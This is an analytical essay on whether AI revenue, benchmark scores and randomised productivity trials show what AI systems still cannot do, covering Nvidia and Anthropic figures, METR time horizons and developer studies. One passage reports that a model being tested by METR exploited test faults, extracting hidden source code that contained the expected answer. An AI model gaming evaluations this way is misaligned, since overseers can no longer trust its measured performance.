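OpenAI's systems presumably didn't become less capable in those two months. Customers could choose between several companies' models, so OpenAI's sales depended partly on how its models compared with the others. Anthropic had a similar experience earlier in the year, when its quarterly growth slowed from 144% to 47%. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes the slowdown to a period when Anthropic's models were less useful in practice than competitors'. One developer's revenue is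 therefore a poor measure of what AI can do. Adding the companies' revenues together removes some of the effect of customers switching, although their different accounting methods make the total approximate.

### Erdil's forecasts and the 2026 figures

Erdil didn't use either company's revenue. He chose Nvidia, which designs most of the chips that run AI, because it publishes accounts every quarter and sells to nearly everyone in the industry. In April 2025 he considered three ways its revenue might grow:

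- **Geometric growth** continues at the same percentage rate. Revenue would reach $20 trillion in seven to eight years, or around 2032 to 2033.
- **Linear growth** adds about $20 billion to annualised revenue every quarter, as Nvidia had done since early 2023. Reaching $20 trillion would take centuries, which Erdil thought far too pessimistic.
- **Intermediate growth** slows by around 30% with each doubling. Erdil found this the most plausible, and his median forecast for full automation of remote work was about 20 years.

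Nvidia has since reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter that ended in October 2026, up 103% from a year earlier. That is an annual rate of $463 billion, up from about $228 billion. Linear growth would have added $80 billion to the annual rate over those four quarters, but it rose by about $235 billion.

Nvidia has so far followed the geometric path. Its revenue of $463 billion would have to grow about 43-fold, or 5.4 doublings, to reach $20 trillion. At the past year's rate, it would do so in early 2032, slightly ahead of Erdil's original dates. Growth shows little sign of slowing yet. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026) puts growth over the latest quarter at 20%, and four quarters at that rate would again slightly more than double revenue.

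A year in which Nvidia's revenue growth didn't slow should make a slowdown look somewhat less likely, but not by much. Erdil's example was the revenue of internet companies, which rose from under $1 billion a year in 1990 to $800 billion in 2000, doubling every year on average. After adjusting for inflation, it has doubled at most twice since then. An observer in 1998 would have seen eight years of reliable growth and no sign that it was about to end. Under the intermediate assumption, each doubling of Nvidia's revenue takes 1.43 times (1/0.7) as long as the one before. If the latest doubling took a year, revenue would still take about 20 years to reach $20 trillion, which puts it in the mid-2040s.

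Extrapolations also depend heavily on which revenue series they use. OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined revenue run rate grew 4.5-fold in about eleven months. If that growth continued, it would reach $20 trillion in about three years, but an extrapolation from only OpenAI's October and November figures would never reach that level. Nvidia's revenue is smoother, but it measures spending on chips, which companies buy partly for work they only hope to sell later.

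A bigger problem is that the threshold assumes customers would pay as much for AI as they now pay in wages. If AI did all remote work for a tenth of the price, the threshold would be $2 trillion, and Nvidia would reach it by the end of 2028 at its current growth rate. We can't tell from revenue alone which price is right, and the choice moves the forecast by more than three years.

Erdil expects high prices, at least initially, because he thinks the first AI systems that can do all remote work will need at least as much computing as the brains of the people they replace. Computers are far better than people at arithmetic, but their advantage shrinks on work that human brains do well. He estimated that they were 1,000 times faster than people at translation and less than 10 times faster at tasks like those performed by OpenAI's Deep Research, a tool that searches the web and writes reports.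 If each brain performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, all the Nvidia data-centre chips in the world at the end of 2024 had the computing capacity of about 4 million brains. If chips keep improving at the present rate, $10 trillion a year would buy about ten times the capacity of all human brains in 20 years.

This gives his 20-year estimate some support independent of revenue trends, but it relies on a very uncertain estimate of how much computing a brain does and assumes that AI is no more efficient than a brain.

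The same estimate weakens Patel's argument a little. If an AI worker needed as much computing as a brain, the chips available at the end of 2024 could have run only a few million of them, so revenue could not have reached trillions quickly, however capable they were. Revenue per chip is a fairer test of capability, because customers would bid up the price of chips that could do a skilled person's job.

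Erdil estimated AI revenue per chip by dividing the industry's revenue, in the low tens of billions of dollars, by a few million H100s, the Nvidia chip he used as a standard unit. The result was about $10,000 a year per H100, or a little over $1 an hour if the chip runs day and night. He said this figure had stayed fairly flat since ChatGPT's release, although models had improved dramatically, and that all the revenue growth had come from adding chips.

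This has probably stopped being true. Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 was about 13 times what it had been a year earlier, while its spending on computing and infrastructure was 4.3 times as high, so revenue per dollar of computing roughly tripled. Some of that increase may be misleading, because the spending includes research, which a young company has to pay for before it has many customers. But broader figures also suggest an increase. OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined third-quarter revenue grew between fivefold and sixfold in a year, while Nvidia's data-centre sales roughly doubled. Even if the computing power in use had tripled, revenue per unit would have nearly doubled, unless the two companies took customers from everyone else.

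### Why revenue can be lower than the value of AI

Revenue is price multiplied by quantity, and competition can push the price far below what a product is worth to its users. Suppose an AI can draft a contract that would otherwise take $100 of a lawyer's time, and running it costs $5. A developer with no rivals might charge $80. With several equally good rivals, the price might fall to $6, and the customer would keep $94 of the value. The AI is equally capable in both cases, but revenue per contract is 93% lower in the second.

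Developers are under this kind of pressure. According to Anthropic's filing, price reductions on new models and contractual discounts reduced its revenue growth between the second and third quarters by about $600 million, to $5.4 billion (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). A source told Reuters that OpenAI has cut the prices of its cheaper models and told investors that usage rose as a result (cited in The Paypers, 2026, *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO*). Forlini adds that a new Google model is taking market share and that Amazon has released an open model, which will presumably make it harder to raise prices.

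If customers respond to a 50% price cut by using AI 50% more, revenue falls by a quarter even though AI is doing more work. Anyone who measured AI's capability by its revenue would think AI had got worse.

Low prices can explain part of the gap between AI revenue and wages, but not all of it. If AI costs a tenth of the wage for the work it does, $131 billion of revenue corresponds to $1.3 trillion of work, or 6.5% of the $20 trillion total. If it costs a hundredth, the same revenue corresponds to $13 trillion. That would be most of the remote work in the world, and employers plainly haven't replaced most of their remote workers.

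Free use also lowers revenue. A student who uses the free version of ChatGPT to understand a chemistry problem may gain a lot and pay nothing. OpenAI now shows ads to some of these users and says the ads bring in $3 billion a year at the current rate. But advertisers pay for users' attention, not for how much the chatbot helps them, so ad revenue could double without any improvement in what the model can do.

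### Why revenue can be higher than the value of AI

Some AI spending is experimental. A bank may buy AI for all its staff because the board wants to see what happens, then cancel a year later. Anthropic's filing provides some evidence that this isn't common among its customers. The company reports net revenue retention of about 900%, meaning that customers from a year earlier now spend about nine times as much in total, even counting those who spent less or left. Since total revenue rose twelve- or thirteenfold, roughly 70% of it appears to come from these existing customers.

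Customers' spending doesn't usually grow when trials fail. But many of these customers were spending very little a year ago, so an expensive trial would also count as growth. The number of customers paying at least $100,000 a year rose from about 950 to more than 11,900 in twelve months, so most of them haven't yet had to decide whether to spend that much for a second year.

AI companies also sell to one another, which makes it easy to count the same money twice. Suppose a retailer pays $100 for a programming tool. The tool's maker pays Anthropic $60 for the model behind it, Anthropic pays a cloud company $40 for computing, and the cloud company pays Nvidia $30 for chips. The four companies report a total of $230 in revenue, but the retailer spent only $100. Adding Nvidia's revenue to the developers' would therefore exaggerate how much AI is worth to its end users.

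Amazon, Google and Microsoft all invest in Anthropic, buy from it, resell its models and compete with it, according to company filings quoted in Mint's *Anthropic shares jump 21% after $107.3 billion IPO breaks record*. When a company invests in a developer that then buys its services, some of the investment comes back to the investor as revenue, even if no outside customer has found a use for AI.

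Sacra, which researches technology companies, reports that Anthropic's five largest customers supplied about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or roughly $8 billion. Even if all five were AI companies with no outside customers, which is very unlikely, three-quarters of the revenue would still come from other customers. Rival developers may also pay for Claude's answers to train their own models, a practice called distillation. According to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth* (2026), the amended filing doesn't include a figure for this revenue.

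### Programming and everything else

Patel made an exception for coding when he said that AI wasn't providing much value, and much of the growth since then has come from coding. The Paypers names Claude Code as a particular source of Anthropic's growth. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026) estimated in the second quarter that the company had 54% of the business market for coding AI, and warned that its revenue would suffer if that market stopped growing.

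Total revenue is therefore much better evidence of AI's ability to program than of its ability to do other jobs. Suppose half of the $131 billion, or about $65 billion, comes from coding. That would equal 11 to 16% of what Daniotti and colleagues estimate the United States spends on programming work, though many of the customers are in other countries. The other $65 billion would have to come from all other remote work, and would equal about a third of 1% of the wages for that work.

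Heavy use of AI for one kind of work and little use for another would be better evidence of a hidden deficiency than low total revenue. Many of the delays that could explain low revenue affect an entire company. If its lawyers have approved the contract and its security staff have checked the software, the accountants should be able to use it as easily as the programmers. If the programmers use it constantly and the accountants hardly use it, perhaps the model isn't very good at accounting.

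Programming has other advantages, though. The work is already in text files, programmers like trying new tools, and software tests catch many of the model's mistakes before they do harm. An accountant may have no quick way to check whether the AI has put an expense in the wrong year. A model that was equally good at both jobs might still sell better to programmers, so higher sales in programming suggest, but don't prove, that AI is worse at accounting.

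### What fast growth says about the missing ability

OpenAI and Anthropic earned far more in 2026 than in 2025, which is compatible with the claim that their systems lack something important. Patel himself expected models to earn hundreds of billions of dollars by 2030 without having automated all knowledge work. If Anthropic's run rate keeps growing by $10 billion a month and OpenAI's stays at $50 billion, their combined run rate will pass $200 billion in mid-2027.

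Patel doesn't seem to have expected revenue to grow this much so soon. Going from $29 billion at the end of 2025 to $200 billion at the end of 2030 requires growth of 47% a year, and reaching $500 billion requires 77%. The actual increase was about 350% in eleven months. Patel wrote that models were becoming more impressive at the rate predicted by people who expect AGI soon, but more useful at the rate predicted by people who expect it late. Revenue growth in 2026 suggests that models became useful faster than that.

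Anthropic's revenue run rate rose from $9 billion to $47 billion in the five months after coding agents took off. Customers took less than a year to start paying for AI that could do more of their work. This suggests that revenue was low in 2025 largely because the earlier models weren't good enough. It is less clear whether customers got their money's worth, since firms can buy AI much faster than they can reorganise around it.

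Revenue growth is therefore evidence against a deficiency that keeps AI from earning much, but not against one that keeps it from replacing whole jobs. A company could spend heavily on an AI that writes code and still need programmers who remember why the last version of the product failed.

Patel's argument risks being circular, and more revenue won't fix that. He says that if someone had shown him Google's Gemini 3 model in 2020, he would have been certain that it could automate half of knowledge work. Since AI companies aren't earning trillions, he concludes that his old idea of AGI was too narrow, and he expects to revise it again in 2030. It is sensible to learn from a mistake like this, but if an AI counts as AGI only when it earns trillions, then an AI that doesn't earn trillions falls short of AGI by definition, which doesn't explain why the revenue is missing.

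His claim about learning on the job is more useful because it could turn out to be wrong. He thinks models may need another five to ten years to learn on the job as well as humans do. If developers earn trillions before then from models that still can't, the lack of some other ability was limiting revenue.

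## Controlled tests of models and of people who use them

Giving an AI system work and seeing where it fails is the most direct way to find out what it can't do. In spring 2025 the best models succeeded about half the time on software tasks that take a skilled person about an hour. Ho (2025), in *Where's my ten minute AGI?*, asked why people still write their own emails when most take far less than an hour to write.

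Ho, a researcher at Epoch AI, thought some people might be underusing AI. The survey he cites supports this only weakly. Of the respondents who never deliberately used AI at work, 58% said the tools weren't helpful, required or used in their work, and only 14% said they didn't understand how to use them. He concluded that the main reasons lay in the systems themselves, and named the narrow range of the tests, the models' unreliability and their lack of context.

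### Tests of one kind of work

METR's time horizons come almost entirely from software tasks, and a horizon measured on one kind of work can be useless for predicting performance on another. Ho, citing his colleague Tamay Besiroglu, notes that a similar analysis of chess would have given the computers of the early 1990s horizons of hours or days, although they could not have done a clerk's job.

Even among computer tasks, the length of task that AI can complete varies enormously with the type of work. OSWorld tests simple jobs on an ordinary desktop, such as changing a setting or editing a spreadsheet. People succeed about 73% of the time and typically need less than two minutes. When Ho wrote, the best AI system scored a little over 40%, although similar systems were succeeding at hour-long programming tasks. Models could also already find facts in texts that would take a person days to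 read.

METR has since looked at other fields, including self-driving and computer use, in *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025). Horizons were growing exponentially there too, but from very different starting points. In its running record, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR currently thinks that horizons across all economically valuable tasks probably span several orders of magnitude.

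How long AI's performance on other work will lag behind its performance on software depends on whether both improve at the same speed. Replying to Ho's essay, METR's Thomas Kwa predicted that tests closer to economic value would be harder by a constant factor, but that AI performance on them would improve at similar rates. Another commenter expected slower improvement on those tests.

Suppose the horizon for office work is a sixteenth of the horizon for software. If both double every four months, office work will reach software's current level in 16 months, and software's horizon will still be 16 times as long. If office work takes eight months to double, it will reach that level in 32 months, and software's horizon will by then be 256 times as long. Either case could explain why AI has transformed programming but barely affected accounting, and a single round of tests isn't enough to distinguish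 them.

### How an hour becomes a minute

A 50% success rate is too low for most paid work. METR fits a curve to each model's results, relating its chance of success to the time a person needs for the task. Any other success rate can be read off the same curve. In the results Ho used, the horizon fell from one hour at 50% to about 15 minutes at 80%. Going from 50% to 80% raises the odds of success from 1:1 to 4:1, so quadrupling the odds meant cutting the task length by a factor of four. For that model, then,

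odds of success = 50% horizon / length of task

A 99% success rate means odds of 99:1, which shrinks a one-hour horizon to about 36 seconds.

The same calculation works for a 2026 model, though the inputs are less certain. The Decoder reports that METR put the 50% horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. Blockchain.News' *Claude Mythos hits 3-hour METR horizon*, a much weaker source, gives an 80% horizon of three hours and six minutes. On these figures, success falls more gradually as tasks get longer, so each increase in reliability requires a larger reduction in task length. The table takes 16 hours as the 50% horizon and extends the curve to higher success rates.

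| Success rate | Odds of success | Longest task, early 2025 | Longest task, Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1:1 | 1 hour | 16 hours |
| 80% | 4:1 | 15 minutes | about 3 hours |
| 90% | 9:1 | 7 minutes | about 70 minutes |
| 95% | 19:1 | 3 minutes | about 30 minutes |
| 99% | 99:1 | 36 seconds | about 4 minutes |

The bottom rows are rough guesses. METR doesn't publish a 99% time horizon because measuring one would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could ruin the result. It does expect horizons at higher success rates to follow the same trend as those at 50% and 80%. If so, the 99% horizon has grown about sevenfold but still only covers tasks about as long as writing a short email.

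The 50% figure has its own problems. METR warns that anything above 16 hours is unreliable with its present tasks, and The Decoder notes that only five of the 228 are that long. Models have also started to cheat. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model sometimes exploited faults in the test. In one task it extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. METR got three very different horizons depending on how it treated these attempts:

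- 11.3 hours if they count as failures, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours
- 71 hours if METR discards them, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours
- more than 270 hours if they count as successes.

METR doesn't consider any of these a robust measurement. It judged from other tests and the long-term trend that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. An employer would want the first version, because copying an answer key doesn't fix the bug.

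People aren't perfectly reliable either. Ho points out that METR's human testers succeeded at only about half of the hour-long tasks. But many of them lacked the right expertise, or gave up because the payment scheme rewarded moving on to easier tasks, so their success rate is a poor standard for judging models.

Whether unreliability stops AI from being useful depends on how long it takes to check for mistakes. For example, an email might take five minutes to write, and an AI might draft it correctly 80% of the time. If checking each draft takes one minute, and the user rewrites the fifth of drafts that fail, the average email takes two minutes, a saving of 60%. If checking takes four minutes, the average is five minutes and the AI saves no time. Unreliability is therefore a good explanation for why nobody has handed over their inbox completely, but a weaker one for why AI hasn't saved people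 time on email.

### What the model hasn't been told

Ho went through emails he had received and asked why an AI hadn't written them. One followed up an earlier conversation about a project. Others discussed a possible job, asked for comments on some work or gave advice to someone interested in Epoch. A model could have produced fluent text for all of them, but it lacked information about what people had said in the earlier conversation or what the sender wanted.

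Some of this is easy to fix, for example by giving the AI access to a calendar. Recording every conversation in an office is technically easy too, but it raises privacy and security problems, and many people would hate it. Ho thinks needs like these are common throughout the economy and help explain why automation has usually required firms to reorganise.

This makes missing context hard to place among the explanations for missing returns. If a model would write the right email if it had the meeting notes, the firm needs to change how it keeps notes, and the delay is diffusion lag. If the model has the notes and still misjudges what a client cares about, it has a hidden deficiency. Patel's claim that models can't learn on the job is a claim about a hidden deficiency. A firm could test it by giving a model everything a new employee sees in the first month, then comparing their work in the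 second.

Firms also can't get around the problem by cutting jobs into tiny pieces, because somebody has to know how the pieces fit together and which piece caused a failure. This is a weakness in an argument Ho considers, that an AI able to do every one-second task could do everything because any long task consists of short ones. METR's tasks are self-contained and largely avoid problems of context, so a long time horizon is little evidence that a model could handle those problems.

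### Automatic marking and human judges

Computers can mark most test answers, but automatic checks may miss flaws that matter to customers. METR has found that scores drop substantially when people judge the whole result instead. In a study summarised in METR's *Notes*, software project maintainers reviewed AI-written fixes that had passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified and would have rejected about half of them. The best score on that benchmark was 81% at the end of 2025, so if the same proportion applied, the fixes would have been good enough to use in only about 40% of tasks.

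METR adds that the agents might do better with human feedback or with more effort to get the best out of them. Reviewers often comment on a junior programmer's first attempt too, but writing those comments takes time that a benchmark score doesn't include.

Two tests built from paid work cover more than coding. One is GDPval, which OpenAI released in September 2025. Its 1,320 tasks come from 44 occupations and were written by professionals with an average of 14 years' experience. They call for work such as legal briefs, engineering designs and nursing care plans. Other professionals compare the AI's work with a human expert's without knowing which is which. At launch the best model was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, which matched or beat the expert 47.6% of the time. By March 2026 OpenAI reported 83% for its own GPT-5.4.

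The Remote Labor Index, which Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety published in October 2025, consists of 240 projects that freelancers had completed for money. The projects span fields including animation, architecture, audio and video games, and took almost 29 hours on average. Human judges decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version as at least as good as the original. The best system at launch met this standard on 2.5% of projects, and by early 2026 the top score was only about 4%.

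Over much the same period, scores on OSWorld rose from Ho's figure of about 40% to 75%, which OpenAI reported for GPT-5.4 on a corrected version of the test. That is slightly above the human score but below the more than 85% that Ho had expected by the end of 2025. So AI improved quickly on short computer tasks and well-specified documents, but hardly at all on long freelance projects. More capable models have come out since then, so this pattern may have changed.

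An AI that completes only 4% of freelance projects may be able to do much more than 4% of the work. Suppose a project has 20 parts, the client rejects it if any part is bad, and the AI does each part properly 85% of the time. It then completes 0.85²⁰, or about 4%, of projects. At 95% per part it would complete 36%, and at 99% it would complete 82%. Real failures aren't independent, as this calculation assumes, but the example shows how a score can stay near zero while the system steadily improves, as Waymo's fare revenue did while every car still needed a driver.

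The score for whole projects better indicates whether a client can do without the freelancer, while the success rate on individual parts matters more for a freelancer who uses AI and fixes the bad parts. GDPval is closer to this second use, but it overstates AI's usefulness in another way, because each task comes with the necessary files and a clear description of what to produce, which a professional had to prepare before the model could start.

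### Experienced programmers in early 2025

These tests measure AI working alone, but most people use it as an assistant. METR tested AI as an assistant between February and June 2025. It recruited 16 experienced developers of open-source software (programs whose code anyone can read and improve), who listed 246 real tasks on projects they had contributed to for years. One participant, Domenic, worked on jsdom, an attempt to write most of a web browser engine in the programming language JavaScript.

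METR randomly assigned each task to be done with or without AI. According to Davison's *Does AI really make coding faster?*, most developers used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet when AI was allowed. Random assignment matters because developers normally choose when to use AI. If they chose it for easier tasks, comparing completion times with and without it would make AI look more helpful than it was.

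The developers expected AI to reduce their working time by 24%, but AI increased it by 19% (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%). After finishing, they still believed that AI had reduced their working time by 20%.

The researchers warned against generalising. eWeek's *Surprise* quotes them as saying that future models might well speed up developers in exactly this setting. They also thought that benchmarks could overstate AI's abilities, because the tasks are tidy, or understate them, because a model working alone can get stuck on a small obstacle that a developer would clear in seconds.

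The developers' familiarity with their projects makes the result less surprising. If they needed only a tenth of the time that newcomers would, as Wiblin thinks possible, a two-hour job on METR's scale would take them 12 minutes. A developer could easily spend longer than that explaining the job to an AI, waiting for the answer and correcting it. The missing context that Ho describes would have mattered most here, because these developers knew an unusual amount that the AI didn't.

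In mid-2025 this trial was strong evidence that test scores overstated AI's usefulness to experts. By late 2026 it is out of date, because it tested tools released before the coding agents that programmers now use.

### The trial that developers didn't want to join

METR began a second trial in August 2025 and published the results the following February (METR 2026). It recruited ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who submitted more than 800 tasks from 143 projects. As before, METR decided at random whether the developers could use AI for each task.

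| Group | Change in time with AI | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All developers, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Returning developers, second trial | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| New developers, second trial | −4% | −15% to +9% |

AI now seemed to save time, but both new confidence intervals include zero. METR thinks the real savings were probably larger, because the developers who expected the most from AI were increasingly unwilling to work without it. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had held back some tasks because they might be randomly assigned to do them without AI. One said he avoided submitting tasks that would take him 20 hours alone but that AI could finish in two.

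Suppose a developer has ten equally long tasks, and AI would save half the time on four of them and 5% on the other six, an average saving of 23%. If the developer keeps the first four out of the trial, METR measures a saving of only 5%. Random assignment still works for the six remaining tasks, but they don't represent all ten.

This assumes that developers can tell which tasks AI speeds up most. They badly misjudged the average effect in the first trial, so they could misjudge this too. But noticing that AI suits one task much better than another is easier than estimating the average time saved, and METR's interviews support its interpretation. METR also says that the problem affected a minority of developers and tasks, which limits the bias.

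Developers' reluctance to give up AI doesn't prove that it saves them much time. One returning developer said he was torn about taking part because "I really like using AI!" People may prefer a tool because it makes work less tedious. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which gave developers less reason to work without AI.

Other problems affected the measurements. Some developers were less likely to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. If they abandoned the slowest ones, the remaining tasks would make work without AI look faster than it was. Some also worked on something else while an agent ran, and then found it hard to say how long the first task had taken. Quality sometimes differed too, since developers might write more tests or documentation in one condition than in the other.

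METR is considering several new designs. It could give everyone the same fixed tasks, but those wouldn't be the developers' own work. It could assign each developer, rather than each task, to work with or without AI. That would stop developers from holding back particular tasks, but even fewer AI enthusiasts would volunteer and the estimates would be less precise. Shorter trials with higher pay might persuade more people to follow the rules.

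As METR says, the change between the trials is weak evidence about how much time AI saved. But it counts against the idea that what slowed experts down in early 2025 was a permanent feature of this kind of AI. Better models and more practice could each explain the improvement, and the trials can't separate their effects.

### Feeling faster

When people won't work without AI, researchers can still ask them how much it helps. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April. The median respondent said that AI made them three times as fast. Median estimates of the increase in the value of their work ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording of the question.

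Both answers could be true. Suppose a researcher spends a 40-hour week on the usual work, and in the same week AI builds an interactive display of the data that would have taken 80 hours by hand. Without AI, all of this would have taken 120 hours, so the researcher is three times as fast. But if the display isn't much use, the week's work is worth hardly more than before. When AI makes a task quick, people spend time on it even if they would never have bothered to do it by hand. An employer who hears an accurate report of "three times faster" and expects three times the value will therefore be disappointed.

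Even the lower figures may be too high. METR's staff, who know about the first trial, reported the smallest gains of any group. METR looked closely at seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could see public work from only two, and was confident that both had exaggerated. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed outside its own circle replied, and enthusiasts may have been the most likely to reply.

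The answers were fairly consistent with one another, however, and the median respondent said they would give up 29% of a month's salary to keep AI for that month. METR considers this weak evidence because employers get most of the benefit of their employees' work, and because the answers varied greatly. A better test would be to take the tools away from some people and measure what they would actually pay to get them back.

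We can't correct these surveys by subtracting the error from the 2025 trial. That trial is the only study METR knows of that collected both beliefs and measurements from the same people on the same tasks, and its 16 participants used tools that are now obsolete. The error could have grown since then, or shrunk as people gained experience.

Estimates of the gain from AI at Anthropic vary widely. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* reports that staff put their own gain at 2x with Claude Opus 4.6 and 4x with Mythos, while Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research thought the true figure was about 1.6x. By October 2026, some employees were claiming up to 12x in informal polls, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR spent eleven weeks at the company that autumn and called these answers very weak evidence. Using internal data, it estimated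 that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice the earlier pace, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times.

Employees could be 12 times as fast at some of their work without the company making progress 12 times as fast, since experiments still have to run and people still have to decide what to try. So the difference isn't all self-deception. METR attributes about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, with great uncertainty, and rules out faster growth in computing power as the cause. If that is right, at least one firm is getting an important return on AI. But before publication, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most useful, and the measure relies on tasks whose answers are easy to check.

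### Customer support, consulting and office email

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025), the best-known study of AI at work, followed about 5,200 customer-support agents as their company gradually introduced a tool that suggested replies during online chats. Agents with the tool resolved 15% more problems an hour on average. The least experienced resolved about 30% more, while the most experienced gained little speed and lost a little quality. The company didn't randomise who got the tool first, but comparing agents who had it with those still waiting rules out many other explanations for the gain.

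The contrast with METR's programmers makes sense because support chats are short and many customers have the same problem. The tool was also trained on the company's past conversations, so it came with much of the context that Ho's emails lacked, and it could pass on what the best agents knew to new ones. An open-source developer with years on one project is more like the most experienced agents, who gained almost nothing.

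*Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (Aouad, Lykouris and Zhong, 2026) reviews experiments on coding and writing in which less skilled workers likewise gained more. But in a university debating competition, the stronger students benefited more because they made better use of the AI's output.

AI can also make people worse at tasks it does badly. In a 2023 experiment with 758 consultants, those using GPT-4 worked about 25% faster on tasks that suited the model. On a task chosen because the model would get it wrong, they were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the correct answer than consultants without AI. The consultants couldn't easily tell the two kinds of task apart, so a firm may lose on the second kind much of what it gains on the first, and see only a small average gain.

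The trial closest to Ho's original question is *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025). It covered 7,137 office workers at 66 firms and gave a random selection of them an AI assistant inside their usual programs for email, meetings and documents. In the second half of the six-month trial, workers who used the assistant spent two fewer hours a week on email and worked less outside normal hours. The researchers detected no change in how much work people did or what kinds of tasks they spent time on.

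Two hours is 5% of a 40-hour week, so AI had begun to save office workers time on email without automating it. Yet their employers might not have noticed. If people used the time to stop working in the evenings, the firm's output and wage bill would be unchanged, and the saving would not appear in its accounts.

### Randomising one worker at a time

All these experiments change individual workers' tools and leave the rest of the firm alone, which makes them convincing about cause and effect. The two groups work in the same company, doing the same kind of work in the same month, so a good economy or a better manager can't explain a difference between them.

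Trials that give AI to individual workers also can't measure the gains from reorganising. In the office trial, an employee with an AI assistant could read email faster, but couldn't cancel a meeting that colleagues without one still wanted to hold. Similarly, a trial that gave one machine in a steam-powered factory its own electric motor would have missed most of the gain from electricity. To measure those gains, researchers would have to assign whole firms, or at least whole offices, either to reorganise around AI or to carry on as before, and then wait a year or two.

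Waiting for results is itself a problem because the tools change in the meantime. METR's second trial took about six months from its start to publication. A time horizon that doubles every four months nearly triples in that time. A study that followed firms for two years would give a much better answer, but the models it covered would no longer be in use.

Gains from AI could also reverse over time. Aouad and colleagues describe a randomised trial in which developers learned a new software library. Those with AI weren't significantly faster, and they scored 17% lower on a later test of their understanding of what they had done. Developers who asked the AI for explanations, or adapted its suggestions themselves, kept more of the skill than those who handed the work to it.

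Aouad and colleagues build a mathematical model of what might follow. Better assistance lets workers put in less effort, but they maintain their skills through that effort, so a firm could gain in the first month and lose over several years. In another version of the model, workers keep their skills but the AI sometimes fails completely. As its successful answers get better, people rely on it more and have less work of their own to fall back on when it fails, so average output can drop even though the AI has improved. Both results depend on the model's assumptions, and the paper doesn't estimate how often either happens in practice. A six-month trial would miss a loss of skill that takes years, and a firm that trained its newest programmers with AI assistance in 2026 might not discover the loss until it needed them to fix something the AI couldn't.

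## Evidence from firms, software output and payrolls

An employer gains from AI only when faster work lowers its costs or produces something customers want. Software is a good place to look for these gains, because AI is strongest at programming and developers' tools record most of the steps between writing code and publishing a product.

### From lines of code to finished software

A developer on GitHub saves a set of related changes as a commit, then opens a pull request asking colleagues to check the changes and merge them into the project. The project periodically publishes a new version, called a release. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers through these steps, using GitHub's public records and Microsoft's data on who used its AI tools.

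They studied three generations of tools. Autocomplete suggests code as the developer types. Interactive agents write and edit code while the developer watches. Autonomous agents work on a task alone and then submit a pull request.

The researchers matched each developer who adopted a tool with a similar one who never did. People often try new tools when they are busy, so the comparison developer also had to be active on the matching date. The comparison data came from exactly one year earlier, when fewer developers would have been using AI without leaving a trace. The table gives the effect 21 to 30 weeks after adoption.

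| Weekly measure | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | Autonomous agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% | +658% |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% | +52% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | +72% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | not reported |

The paper's best-known figures, 180% more commits and 30% more releases, are the sums of the entries in those two rows. Autonomous agents add nothing to releases because they can't publish them. The autocomplete figures come from people who subscribed in 2022 and the others from people who adopted agents in 2025, so 180% isn't an increase the researchers observed in any one group.

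The figures also average each developer's percentage change, so someone who goes from one commit a week to two counts as much as someone who goes from 100 to 200. Interactive agents raised commits by 217% among the least active quarter of developers but by 62% among the most active, who write most of the code. Total output therefore rose by less than these averages.

The researchers checked whether adopters were simply entering a busy period by running the same comparison on two tools without AI. A paid GitHub subscription had no lasting effect, but developers made 23% more commits after adopting Docker, a tool for packaging software. Even if that 23% were all bias, most of the 109% increase for interactive agents would remain. The result for releases is less certain, because Claude Code users published 29% more but the estimates for GitHub's interactive agent and OpenAI's Codex were close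 to zero.

Other GitHub data show a much smaller effect. Daniotti and colleagues found that programmers contributed 2.4% more code when AI wrote about 30% of it, and *Data from: Who is using AI to code?* (2026), the dataset released with the finished paper, puts the gain at 3.6%. Those data mostly predate agents, but so does the 36% estimate for autocomplete. The tenfold difference suggests that the estimate depends heavily on which programmers the researchers compare.

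### Why releases rose less than code

Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains by weak links. Each stage combines the output of the previous one with human work, such as checking and coordination, and more code is a poor substitute for that work. They fitted a simple model to the autocomplete results, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.25. In this model, if one stage's output is multiplied by g, the next stage's output is multiplied by

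(0.75/g³ + 0.25)^(−1/3)

With unlimited code, the first term disappears and the number of files rises by 59%, but releases, four stages later, rise by only 9%. Autocomplete raised releases by about 10%, so according to the model it had already produced all the gains possible from writing code faster. Agents did better because they also helped with later stages.

The model is crude because it fits two numbers to five results and assumes that every stage works in the same way. AI also tends to write long-winded code, which could explain part of the steepest drop in the table, from lines to files. The researchers point out that wordiness can't explain the later drop from commits to releases. But release counts can miss real improvements, because a team that publishes a new version on the first of every month will still have 12 releases a year, however much AI adds to each one.

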